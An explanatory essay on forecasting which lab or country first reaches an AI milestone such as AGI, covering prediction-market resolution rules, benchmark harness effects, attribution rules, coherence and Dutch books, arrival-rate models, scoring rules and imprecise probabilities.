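# Forecasting Which Developer or Country Reaches an AI Milestone First: Probabilities, Ranges and Belief Functions

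## What it means to be first, and who counts as an actor

Forecasters, prediction-market traders and policy analysts regularly try to estimate which company or country will be first to reach some level of artificial intelligence (AI). The usual target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person across tasks. Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) collects crowd forecasts on this question, and several betting sites sell contracts on closely related questions.

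It is difficult to estimate who will reach an AI milestone first because nobody has a complete list of the candidates, and much of the evidence points to a group, such as American labs, without identifying one member. Statisticians and philosophers have developed several ways to express this kind of uncertainty, and the same evidence can look quite different in each. All of them require a question with a definite answer, which many questions about AI races don't have.

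A workable question has four parts. A *milestone* is a stated level of AI capability, with a rule for deciding when someone has reached it. An *actor* is a company, government, university or country that could reach the milestone first. The question also needs a deadline, or an explicit decision to have none, and a rule for who settles it and on what evidence.

*Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, a question on the play-money betting site Manifold, has all four. The milestone is an AI that performs at or above the level of human professionals in at least 95% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, though a widespread consensus among AI researchers that AGI has arrived overrides that test. The question lists eight actors, from OpenAI/Microsoft to universities and independent researchers. Voting closes at the end of 2029. The winner is whoever achieves human-level AGI and is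 first to show it publicly, through a demonstration, a peer-reviewed paper or other verifiable evidence. Manifold's *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* is narrower and concerns a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. It has no effective deadline, because its creator expects to extend the closing date until a lab succeeds, and the evidence comes from an outside leaderboard.

"AGI" can refer to different milestones. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. ARC Prize, the non-profit behind ARC-AGI-3, defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that outperformed humans at most paid work after enormous amounts of training, but learned new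 skills more slowly than a person, would meet OpenAI's definition but not ARC Prize's. Two labs could therefore each be first to AGI under different definitions.

### Reaching, announcing and leading

A company can reach an AI milestone without announcing it, and it can also claim AGI for a system that falls short. Some contracts with "achieve" in the title nevertheless pay out on announcements. *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a contract shown in the Solflare crypto wallet, pays if OpenAI announces by the end of 2029 that it has attained AGI, and OpenAI is the only source of verification. A trader who expects OpenAI to build AGI in 2028 but hide it until after 2029 should therefore bet against the contract, while one who expects a false announcement by the deadline should bet in favour.

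Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* has tighter terms. A company must state explicitly that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI, and phrases such as "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" do not qualify. Only companies count, so the contract would not pay out if a government laboratory built AGI and announced it.

The release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 showed how much such wording matters. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account in The New Stack that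 Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Business Standard noted that the launch materials contained no formal claim of AGI. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reported that the chief executive of another company, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, then wrote on X that Astra had achieved AGI.

Under the terms for "any company", OpenAI probably did not announce AGI, because Brockman gave a personal view and Huang spoke for Nvidia, which did not build the system. Looser terms could give the opposite result. Manifold's *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?* settled as NO for that earlier model, but statements from key executives would have counted. Polymarket, one of the two largest prediction markets, has a contract on OpenAI announcing AGI by the end of 2026. Its terms, as reproduced on the site Struct, allow official information from OpenAI or its representative,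 and also a consensus of credible reporting. A company president at a press briefing is arguably a representative.

Prices on announcements and prices on achievements measure different things. The Information reported at one point that prices on Polymarket and Kalshi implied an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI in the following year, while two Manifold markets had Google DeepMind as the favourite to develop AGI first. These prices are compatible, because DeepMind could be more likely to develop AGI first and OpenAI more likely to say that it has. They also cover different periods, since only the Polymarket and Kalshi prices are limited to a single year.

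Release is a separate event. Polymarket's contract on the release of GPT-6, also on Struct, required access for the general public, so a closed beta or private access would not count. Developers can get strong results from models that outsiders cannot use. In November 2026 AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), relaying a report in The Verge, described OpenAI's claim that an upcoming cybersecurity model had autonomously scanned the Linux kernel and found 948 flaws that let a local user gain extra privileges. If the milestone were "an AI finds 900 such flaws", OpenAI would have reached it with an unreleased model, and a rival that released a weaker product in the meantime would still be second. Some models are never released. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* mentions that OpenAI abandoned the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. A forecaster who watches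 only public releases will see some milestones late and may credit the wrong lab.

Topping a leaderboard on a given date is different from all of these. Markets on the "best AI model" at the end of a month pay out on that basis. Somebody is always on top, whether or not anyone has crossed a threshold, and the leader can change the following week, whereas only one actor can be first to a milestone and that doesn't change later.

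### How the test set-up can decide the winner

A numerical benchmark helps settle arguments about wording, but the way someone runs the test can matter as much as the passing score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on the day of Astra's release, gives the model two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference comes from the *harness*, the software around a model that controls what it can see and what it keeps between moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. ARC Prize treats the Standard results as a comparison of different companies' models under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter results as a measure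 of how well a model performs with its maker's own memory features.

The score also depends on reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% at maximum effort, 54.8% at high and 38.6% at medium. On the Provider Adapter, it scored 96.7% with effort set to none.

If the milestone is set at 50% on that scale, Astra passes on either harness, provided the tester chooses high effort or above on the Standard one. If it is set at 75%, Astra passes only with the Provider Adapter. If a rival's model then scores 80% on the Standard harness a month later, people who agree on every measurement could still disagree about who reached 75% first. OpenAI did if the Provider Adapter counts, and otherwise the rival did.

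Mix-ups of this kind have already been published. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traced a widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and admitted that The Next Web had printed it too. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. OpenAI also had a reasonable complaint about that harness. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that keeping the model's reasoning and compressing its history raised Sol's score on the public puzzles from 13.3% to 38.3%, and argued that such settings best match real-world use. Neither harness is the single correct one, so a forecasting question should specify which one counts before anyone bets on it.

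Harnesses also make it harder to say who reached a milestone. The Next Web reports that Nvidia built one that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level. One could credit the result to Anthropic, Nvidia or both.

Traders in the Manifold market on the 50% mark argued over this months before Astra appeared. Its creator had seen a blog post that reported an unverified score of roughly 80% on the public puzzles, using an older Anthropic model in a fairly trivial harness. Another trader objected that the public puzzles are much easier than the private ones. The creator leaned towards counting only relatively plain models, fearing that the market would otherwise resolve in favour of whichever lab first submitted a harness for verification. One trader replied that no objective definition of such scaffolding exists, and another preferred to follow the official leaderboard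 and credit the lab behind the underlying model. That last proposal is the simplest, but ARC Prize now intends to list scores from both harnesses, so the leaderboard alone would not settle the question for a model that passes on one and fails on the other.

Even an undisputed score of 99.9% would settle only a question about ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize wrote that it was not claiming Astra is AGI, because the benchmark's games are closed and deterministic, unlike the real world.

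### Who gets the credit

Large AI projects often involve several organisations, so a forecasting question needs rules for deciding which one gets credit. The Manifold market on human-level AGI has fairly detailed ones. In a joint project, the win goes to the partner that clearly leads the core research and development. If no partner clearly leads, an arbitrary tie-break gives the win to whichever is higher on the market's list. OpenAI/Microsoft is at the top, so it would win any such project it took part in.

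Mergers follow the same principle. In an example from the market's creator, if Meta acquired Anthropic and Anthropic led the research, Anthropic would win even if it used Meta's money and infrastructure. University research funded by a firm counts for the university, so AGI from Stanford with Google funding would count for the academic entry. If Google collaborated with Stanford and either led the research or shared it with no clear leader, Google would win. Government-led laboratories count as a government. Government-funded work counts for a private company if the company mainly carries it out.

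In Manifold's *Who will lead the AGI race end of 2025?*, a win by an acquired firm counts for the buyer, and a merger splits the win in proportion to the two firms' valuations. If Meta had bought Anthropic, a success by Anthropic's researchers would have counted for Meta in this market but for Anthropic in the market on human-level AGI. A forecaster using the buyer-takes-all rule has to include the chance of a takeover in Meta's probability, while under the research-leader rule a takeover matters only if it changes who leads the research.

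A national project in which company researchers work under state direction is probably the hardest case to write a rule for, because "government-led" and "mainly carried out by a private company" could both describe it.

The market on human-level AGI doesn't mention nationality and doesn't need to, because its options are organisations and types of organisation. A question about countries needs a rule for assigning nationality, since a company may have its headquarters in one country, its data centres in another and its largest investors in a third. Country questions can also go wrong in simpler ways. Manifold's *Will China or the US announce 'AGI' first?* resolves YES if either country makes an announcement and NO if neither does by the end of 2030. A price of 60% would mean a 60% chance that at least one of them announces, regardless of which comes first.

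### The list of answers

The *frame* is the list of possible answers to a question. The answers must be *exclusive*, meaning that no two can be true together, and *exhaustive*, meaning that at least one must be true. The list in Manifold's *What will be true about the first AGI* is not a frame, because entries such as "Developed by a Chinese company" and "Infinite context window" could both turn out true, so the probabilities can properly add up to more than 100%. Lists of companies can overlap less visibly. The market on the end of 2025 had separate entries for OpenAI and Microsoft, which are partners, and only an attribution rule makes such entries exclusive.

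Writers usually make a list of actors exhaustive by adding a *catch-all*, the answer "Other", which covers every actor not listed separately. Such an *unlisted actor* may be a firm that the forecaster knows but left out, or one that nobody has thought of yet. *Refinement* means splitting one answer into several, such as dividing "Other" into named firms. The market on human-level AGI has a refined catch-all, with separate entries for another specific company, for a government or coalition of governments, and for universities, non-profits and independent researchers, though "another specific company" is still a catch-all for companies.

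An invented race illustrates these terms. Labs A and B are American, lab C is Chinese, and Other is everyone else, in any country. The milestone is a stated level of capability with an agreed test, and the frame is {A, B, C, Other}. All numbers given for these labs are illustrative and are not forecasts about real labs. "An American actor is first" is a wider claim than "A or B is first", because Other may contain an American start-up or a US government laboratory. Answering the country question exactly would require dividing Other by nationality.

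"Other" also differs from "nobody by the deadline", because it is true only if somebody has reached the milestone. If nobody has, all four answers are false, so a question with a deadline needs a fifth answer or a rule for that case. One solution is to ask who is first *given that someone is*. If there is a 50% chance that anyone reaches the milestone by the deadline and a 20% chance that A is first by then, the conditional probability for A is 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40.

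Another solution, used in the market on human-level AGI, is to declare the actor with the most progress the winner if nobody succeeds in time. Suppose the chance that nobody succeeds is 0.50, and that the judge would then pick A with probability 0.60, B with 0.20, and C and Other with 0.10 each. Half of each figure is added to that actor's chance of being first by the deadline.

| Answer | First by the deadline | First, given that someone is | First, or most progress if nobody is |
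|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Other | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Nobody | 0.50 | – | – |

Lab A's chance is 20%, 40% or 50% depending on the column, though the forecaster's opinion about the race is the same in every one. Anyone comparing forecasts from different sites should check which column each belongs to.

The conditional version has its own drawback, because its numbers depend on the deadline. Today's leaders are the likely winners if someone reaches the milestone within a year, but if it takes thirty years, the winner may well be a company that does not exist yet. The invented race uses the conditional question with a single fixed deadline, so the frame excludes "nobody" and keeps its four answers.

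### Two kinds of uncertainty and three ways to express them

The outcome of tossing a fair coin is uncertain because of randomness. The chance of heads is known to be one half, and further study will not improve the prediction. A coin of unknown bias adds ignorance, because its chance of heads might be anything, but a few hundred tosses would greatly reduce that ignorance. Uncertainty about an AI race includes a good deal of ignorance, and a forecast of 0.40 for lab A looks the same whether it is based on years of relevant data or on a guess.

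Three methods treat that ignorance differently. The most familiar gives each answer in the frame one probability, and the probabilities add up to 1, as in the table. Another gives each answer a range, from the lowest to the highest probability consistent with the evidence, such as 0.30 to 0.50 for lab A. The third, the belief function, can assign support to a set of answers without dividing it among them. For example, if the evidence indicates that an American lab is ahead but not which one, a forecaster might assign 0.6 to "A or B".

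## One probability for each actor

In the invented race, a forecaster who gives each answer a single probability might choose 0.40 for lab A, 0.30 for lab B, 0.20 for lab C and 0.10 for Other. None of the numbers can be negative, and they add up to 1. Only one answer can be true, so the probability of a group is the sum of its members' probabilities. "A or B" gets 0.70, and "anyone except A" gets 0.60.

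### Why the numbers should add up to 1

The best-known argument that someone's opinions about an AI race have to follow these rules is about betting. The British philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti developed it separately. Ramsey (1931), in *Truth and probability*, argued that the odds at which a person would accept a bet can measure how strongly they believe something. De Finetti (1937), in *La prévision*, went further and treated the degree of belief and the betting price as the same thing.

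A probability can be treated as the fair price of a ticket that pays $1 if an answer is true and nothing otherwise. A forecaster who gives lab A a probability of 0.40 should be willing to buy or sell A's ticket for 40 cents. If her probabilities for A, B, C and Other are 0.40, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.15, they add up to 1.10, and a bookmaker can sell her all four tickets for $1.10. Exactly one ticket will pay $1, so she loses 10 cents whoever wins. If her probabilities added up to 0.90, the bookmaker could buy all four tickets from her for 90 cents, and she would owe $1, again losing 10 cents.

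The same thing happens if she prices a group inconsistently with its members. Suppose she values A at 0.40 and B at 0.30 but "A or B" at only 0.60. The bookmaker sells her the A and B tickets and buys the "A or B" ticket from her.

| Winner | Her tickets on A and B, bought for $0.70 | Her ticket on "A or B", sold for $0.60 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | +$0.30 | −$0.40 | −$0.10 |
| C or Other | −$0.70 | +$0.60 | −$0.10 |

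A set of bets that guarantees one side a loss is a *Dutch book*. Prices are *coherent* if no Dutch book can be made from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows how to construct a Dutch book for every way of breaking the rules of probability. It also covers the converse, which Lehman and Kemeny each proved in 1955. Roughly, if the prices obey the rules, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. Without the converse, the argument for obeying the rules would be weak, because prices that obey them might still allow a guaranteed loss.

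One objection is that the forecaster can refuse to bet, or may never meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit her. Another, from the philosopher Alan Hájek, is that incoherent prices also make a guaranteed *gain* possible if someone trades with her in the opposite direction. He called this the "Czech Book" argument, and answered it by assuming that people accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones. But the case against incoherent prices arguably doesn't need a bookmaker. A ticket on A and a ticket on B together pay exactly what a ticket on "A or B" pays, so the forecaster in the table values the same payoff at both 70 and 60 cents. Ramsey and de Finetti both regarded incoherence as a kind of inconsistency, and this version of the argument holds even if she never places a bet.

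The assumption of a single price is harder to defend. Someone who knows little about lab A might buy its ticket at 30 cents or less, sell it at 50 cents or more, and refuse to trade in between. She isn't open to a sure loss, and the argument gives her no reason to settle on a single price.

Coherence is also a very weak requirement, since forecasts of 0.97 and zero for Other are both coherent. Suppose a forecaster leaves Other off the list and gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.44, 0.33 and 0.23. These add up to 1, so she would pay $1 for all three tickets, though they return $1 only if a listed lab wins. She has in effect given every outsider a probability of zero. If her numbers had added up to 0.90, a bookmaker could not have guaranteed a profit from the shortfall, because the missing 0.10 could be the chance that someone else wins.

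Real forecasts can add up to more than 1 and still be coherent if the answers overlap. In July 2025, the forecasts on Metaculus' *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023) were 76% for a for-profit group, 15% for a government, 5% each for a non-profit and the open-source community, 4% for a university and 1% for Other, a total of 106%. In October 2024, the forecasts on separate yes-or-no questions about four types of group added up to 113%. One of these questions was MaxR's *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI*, which asks about universities. A company can work on a government project, and a university can be a non-profit, so more than one of these answers could be true. If a rule assigned every winner to exactly one type, a forecaster who bet at those probabilities would pay $1.06 or $1.13 for a guaranteed $1.

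### From arrival times to a forecast of the winner

Coherence alone doesn't determine the probabilities, so a forecaster needs a method for choosing them. One way is to estimate how quickly each actor is likely to reach the milestone and then calculate each one's chance of getting there first.

The simplest model gives each actor a constant yearly rate. If lab A's rate is 0.30, its chance of succeeding on any day when it has not yet succeeded is 0.30/365, or about 0.08%. Its chance of succeeding within a year is 26% rather than 30%, because A can succeed only once. The model also assumes that the actors are independent, so a delay at one lab does not change the others' rates.

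Suppose that A has a rate of 0.30, B 0.20 and C 0.15, and that there are twenty outsiders with a rate of 0.01 each. The rates add up to 0.85. Consider any short period before anyone has succeeded. A's chance of succeeding in that period is 0.30 times its length, and the chance that somebody succeeds is 0.85 times its length. If somebody does succeed, the winner is therefore A with probability 0.30/0.85, or 35%. That fraction is the same for every period, so it's also A's chance of winning the whole race:

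P(A is first) = A's rate / sum of all rates

Calculus gives the same result. The chance that nobody has succeeded after *t* years is e^(−0.85*t*), and integrating 0.30 × e^(−0.85*t*) over all future times gives 0.30/0.85. With a two-year deadline, the chance that nobody succeeds is e^(−1.7), or about 18%, and each actor's chance of winning by the deadline is its share of the remaining 82%.

| Actor | Yearly rate | First, with no deadline | First within two years |
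|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 35% | 29% |
| B | 0.20 | 24% | 19% |
| C | 0.15 | 18% | 14% |
| Twenty outsiders together | 0.20 | 24% | 19% |
| Nobody | – | – | 18% |

(The columns don't add up to 100% because of rounding.) Each outsider has only about a 1.2% chance, so a forecaster who considered them one at a time could reasonably dismiss every one, but together they are as likely to win as lab B.

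If every actor works twice as fast, all the rates and their sum double, so the shares stay the same. But the chance that nobody succeeds within two years falls from 18% to 3%, and the median wait falls from about ten months to five. Under this model, news that speeds up the whole field equally, such as cheaper chips for everyone, should change the forecast date without changing each actor's probability of being first.

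This result depends on the rates staying in the same proportion, and they probably won't if a long race lets new companies in. Suppose the question has no deadline, and newcomers enter after two years and raise the outsiders' combined rate from 0.20 to 0.65. There is an 82% chance that the race ends before they arrive, in which case Other's share is 24%. There is an 18% chance that it continues, and Other's share is then 0.65/1.30, or 50%. Overall, Other wins with probability 28%. If everyone works at half speed but the newcomers still arrive after two years, the race is more likely to last until they enter, so Other's chance rises to 35% and A's falls from 33% to 30%.

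Copying has a similar effect. Suppose that B and C can copy A's methods after one year and then match A's rate. A then wins 32% of the time and C 22%. Doubling all the rates while copying still takes a year favours A, the leader, because the race more often ends before copying helps. A's chance rises to 34% and C's falls to 19%.

Labs that use the same published research aren't independent either. A single new technique could bring A and B to the milestone on the same day. If such an event has a yearly rate of 0.10, added to the existing total of 0.85, the race has a 0.10/0.95, or 11%, chance of ending in this tie. The question's tie-break rule would then decide the winner.

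A forecaster who doesn't believe rates are constant can still combine dates and winners by estimating each actor's chance of winning if the milestone comes early and if it comes late. If there is a 60% chance that it comes early, and A would win 45% of early races and 20% of late ones, A's overall chance is 0.60 × 0.45 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.35. This matches the constant-rate answer by coincidence, but with this method a change in the expected date would also change A's chance.

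### What Metaculus forecasters expect

Metaculus' question on who will develop the first AGI opened on 7 August 2025 and is due to close at the end of 2075. It has six options, including Other. Metaculus also displays the current leaders beside related questions, such as RyanBeck's *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* (2024). On 21 November 2025, the figures displayed there showed Alphabet, Google's parent company, with a clear lead. By 7 June 2026, the figures on Metaculus had changed mainly in Anthropic's favour.

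| Date | Forecasters | Alphabet | Anthropic | OpenAI | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2025 | 61 | 35.2% | 17.7% | 21.5% | 25.6% |
| 7 June 2026 | 78 | 33.1% | 26.4% | 21.6% | 18.9% |

In June, 10.5 points of the last column belonged to Other and the remaining 8.4 to two further options. Anthropic had gained 8.7 points since November. Most of that gain came from the three smallest options, while Alphabet lost about two points and OpenAI did not change. These shifts may reflect the views of the seventeen additional people who had joined, rather than forecasters changing their minds. In late October 2026, Metaculus still counted only 98 forecasters on this question, compared with about 1,900 on the date of the first general AI system.

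Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes the community forecast as a time-weighted median of everyone's forecasts, so the published shares are not any one person's opinion. Medians don't always add up to 1. If three people give three labs probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6), the median for each lab is 0.3 and the total is 0.9, so a site that wants the shares to add up to 1 has to rescale them. The rescaled forecast would give each lab one third, even though each person strongly favoured one lab.

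The question runs for fifty years, but the crowd expects the race to end much sooner, which may explain why it gives Other only a 10.5% chance. In the same October 2026 figures, the central estimate for the first general AI system was November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036, so newcomers would have to move quickly. Some forecasters do expect newcomers. On a separate Metaculus question in June 2026 about the number of new leading AI labs, 41 people gave 49.8% to "0 or 1" and so about half to two or more. That forecast is compatible with the 10.5% for Other, because a new lab could join the leaders without beating them to AGI.

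Different rules can produce a different favourite. In November 2025, when Metaculus had Alphabet well ahead, the Manifold market on human-level AGI had OpenAI/Microsoft at 29% and Google at 24%. Manifold's rules combine OpenAI and Microsoft into one entry and require a winner even if nobody succeeds in time. Its three catch-all entries were another company at 10%, a government at 9%, and universities, non-profits and independent researchers at 0.7%. Their total of 19.7% isn't comparable with Metaculus' Other, because the two sites list different actors by name.

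### Scoring a forecast

Once somebody has won, a scoring rule can grade the forecasts. The two most common are the Brier score and the logarithmic score.

The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* defines the Brier score for yes-or-no questions as the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For a question with several answers, one can add up the squared differences over all of them, so that a perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. The logarithmic score, or log score, is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the winner. It is 0 for a perfect forecast and falls towards minus infinity as that probability approaches zero.

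Both are *proper scoring rules*, which means that a forecaster expects the best score by reporting what she believes. A rule that used the probability given to the winner as the score would not be proper. Someone who believes (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10) would expect 0.30 from reporting those probabilities, but 0.40 from claiming that A is certain to win.

The table compares three forecasts for A, B, C and Other. They differ mainly in their probability for Other. The last comes from the constant-rate model. Lower Brier scores are better, and so are log scores closer to zero.

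| Forecast | Brier if A wins | Brier if Other wins | Log if A wins | Log if Other wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44, 0.33, 0.22, 0.01 | 0.47 | 1.33 | −0.82 | −4.61 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.10 | −0.92 | −2.30 |
| 0.35, 0.24, 0.18, 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.80 | −1.04 | −1.45 |

Giving Other 1% rather than 10% improves the log score by about 0.1 if any of the three named labs wins, and worsens it by 2.3 if an outsider does. The lower figure therefore gives a better expected score only if the real chance of an outsider winning is below about 4%. With the Brier score, the threshold is about 5.5%, assuming A, B and C keep the same relative proportions.

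The scoring rules differ more for smaller probabilities. If an outsider won, cutting Other from 1% to 0.1% would change the log score from −4.6 to −6.9, but the Brier score only from 1.33 to 1.36. Metaculus prefers log scores because one of its main aims is to forecast rare events with large consequences. Log scores also seem right for a question where the surprise would be a winner nobody took seriously, though one very bad forecast can then outweigh many good ones.

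The log score is also unaffected by how a forecaster divided the probability among the losers. This property is called *locality*. *Scoring Rules*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, illustrates it with two very different forecasts of the goals in a football match that get the same log score. In the invented race, forecasts of (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10) and (0.90, 0, 0, 0.10) both have a log score of −2.30 if Other wins. Their Brier scores are 1.10 and 1.62, and the second is worse because that forecaster was confidently wrong about A.

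An outsider has already won one contest of this kind. Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* (2025) listed six AI companies and "Another organization". The final crowd forecast, from 23 people, gave OpenAI 29%, "Another organization" 28%, Google 17% and the other four companies single-figure percentages. Since the answer was "Another organization", that forecast's log score would be −1.27 and its Brier score 0.65, both better than the −1.95 and 0.86 for giving all seven answers equal probability. With 1% on the catch-all, the log score would have been −4.61. The contest was over a ranking, and its result doesn't imply that outsiders have a 28% chance of reaching AGI first, but it does show that a forecaster who treats the catch-all as a formality can score much worse.

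One such result is not enough to judge a forecaster. Someone who gave "Other" a 10% probability may have been right to do so even if "Other" won. Scores become informative over many questions, but the race to AGI will happen only once, and few other questions will resemble it.

Questions that might resolve early pose another difficulty on Metaculus, which averages scores over a question's whole planned life and counts the time after resolution as zero. If the AGI question were settled at the end of 2030, forecasts would be scored for only about a tenth of its fifty years. The rule is meant to keep the scoring proper. Without it, a forecaster could gain by exaggerating the chances of today's leaders in the first few years, when an early finish would favour them, and shifting probability to newcomers later.

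### Equal ignorance depends on the list

The main objection to single probabilities concerns forecasters with little or no evidence. The traditional advice for them is the *principle of indifference*, which gives answers equal probabilities if there is no reason to favour any of them. But those probabilities depend on how the answers are listed.

| List of answers | Lab C's chance | All twenty outsiders |
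|---|---|---|
| C; not C | 50% | at most 50% |
| A or B; C; Other | 33% | 33% |
| A; B; C; Other | 25% | 25% |
| A; B; C; each outsider separately | 4% | 87% |

Every row describes the same race and the same total lack of evidence. Lab C's chance nevertheless ranges from 4% to 50%. Grouping by country rather than by lab makes a difference too. With one answer each for the United States, China and the rest of the world, a Chinese winner gets 33%. On the Manifold list for the end of 2025, which had seven American companies, a single entry for "A Chinese company" and Other, equal shares would give the Chinese entry 11% and the seven Americans 78%. The actual market in April 2025 had the Chinese entry at 3%. Traders were clearly using evidence, but someone without any would have taken a view on China from the market creator's decision not to list Chinese firms separately. (Experiments have found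 that the list also sways people who do have evidence, which is a matter of psychology rather than logic.)

Metaculus' scoring has a version of the same problem. Its Baseline score compares a forecast with equal shares for all the options, which Metaculus calls "an impartial baseline: a flat prior". Metaculus rescales the log score so that equal shares earn 0 and a perfect forecast earns 100. Suppose someone gave lab A 20% and A won. With four options, an equal share is 25%, and the forecast scores −16. If the question had split Other into five entries, an equal share would be 12.5%, and the same forecast for A would score +23. The baseline therefore depends on how the question divides the options. This doesn't affect the incentive to be honest, since everyone who answers the question has the same list, but it does make scores hard to compare between questions.

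The objection is also that a single number hides how much evidence supports it. A forecaster who has studied forty comparable technology races, and found that outsiders won ten, might give Other 25%. A forecaster who has studied none might also give Other 25%, because it is one of four possible answers. A government deciding whether to monitor small AI companies would want to know which of these forecasts it had received.

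### How Bayesians reply

Bayesians, who represent all uncertainty with probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in, have an answer to the second part. The two forecasters agree now, but they would respond differently to news. If an outsider wins another comparable race, the first forecaster has seen eleven outsider wins in forty-one races and moves from 25% to 27%. If the second forecaster started as if each of the four answers had already won one race, she counts two wins for Other out of five and moves to 40%. The headline figure doesn't show this difference in their evidence, but the Bayesian's full model does, since it can include a probability distribution over the probabilities themselves.

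That is a good defense of the forecaster, but it doesn't help a reader who sees only the 25%. The second forecaster's imaginary starting wins also depend on the list of actors. If she had begun with one imaginary win for each of twenty-three actors, Other would have started at 87%.

The usual reply to the dependence on the list is that nobody should apply equal shares mechanically. A forecaster can use a *structured prior*, a starting forecast based on what she knows about how the race works. The constant-rate model, for example, starts with the actors and their speeds, so it gives the same result however somebody later groups them. If twelve of the twenty outsiders are American, their combined chance is 0.12/0.85, or 14%. Adding the chances of A and B gives a 73% chance that an American actor is first, whether the question lists labs, countries or both. Splitting Other into twenty names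 leaves its total at 24%.

This solves the problem for groupings of the same actors, but it doesn't determine how many actors there are. Twenty outsiders and 0.01 a year were assumptions, and a forecaster could hardly defend them against someone who preferred ten or forty outsiders. Bayesians therefore recommend *sensitivity analysis*, which means changing the doubtful assumptions and seeing which conclusions still hold.

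| Outsiders, at 0.01 a year each | A | B | C | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 27% | 20% | 13% |
| 20 | 35% | 24% | 18% | 24% |
| 40 | 29% | 19% | 14% | 38% |

In every row, A is one and a half times as likely to win as B and twice as likely as C. But the favourite changes, because forty outsiders together have a better chance of winning than A does. The chance of Other nearly triples between the first row and the last, and the forecaster has no data to settle which row is right.

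She could still give each row a weight and average them. With equal weights, Other gets 25%. A Bayesian would say that this is her probability and that she should act on it. A critic would reply that equal weights apply the principle of indifference again, to three rows she happened to choose, and that rows for 20, 40 and 80 outsiders would have given a different average. If she has no better reason for the weights, it is more informative to publish the spread from 13% to 38%.

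## Ranges of probability instead of single numbers

A forecaster who can't say whether Other's chance is 13% or 38% can report the whole range. Theories of *imprecise probability* give rules for such ranges that are as exact as the rules for single probabilities. The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley did much to develop these theories, Walley most fully in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). Both thought that a range could be the right response to thin evidence. On their view, the forecaster's evidence doesn't support an exact probability, and thinking harder would not produce one.

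Suppose she gives lab A a probability of 0.30 to 0.50 in the invented race, lab B 0.15 to 0.30, lab C 0.10 to 0.20 and Other 0.05 to 0.25. These ranges describe a *credal set*, the set of all probability distributions she does not rule out. Here it contains every list of four numbers that lie within the ranges and add up to 1. The forecast (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10) is in the set, and so is the constant-rate forecast with twenty outsiders, which gives Other 0.24. The version with forty outsiders is not in the set because it gives Other 0.38.

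The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a credal set to a committee in which each member has one complete forecast. All members agree that A is at least as likely to win as B, because A's lowest probability equals B's highest. They disagree about whether B or C is more likely to win. One member might give B 0.30 and C 0.10, and another B 0.15 and C 0.20.

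This is different from thinking that B and C are equally likely. Someone who valued tickets on B and C equally would prefer C's ticket if a bookmaker added a cent to its prize. The forecaster with ranges could remain undecided, because a cent is far too little to outweigh the committee's disagreement.

### Buying and selling prices

De Finetti's betting argument assumes that anyone unwilling to buy a ticket at a given price would be willing to sell it at that price. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, C. A. B. Smith questioned that assumption in 1961, and Walley built his theory on Smith's work. An answer's *lower probability* is the highest price at which one would buy its ticket, and its *upper probability* is the lowest price at which one would sell it. The forecaster would pay at most 30 cents for lab A's $1 ticket and would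 sell it for no less than 50 cents.

Lower and upper probabilities determine each other. If the forecaster sells A's ticket for 50 cents, she gains 50 cents if A loses the race and loses 50 cents if A wins. She would get the same result by buying a ticket on "anyone except A" for 50 cents. The upper probability of A is therefore 1 minus the lower probability of "anyone except A".

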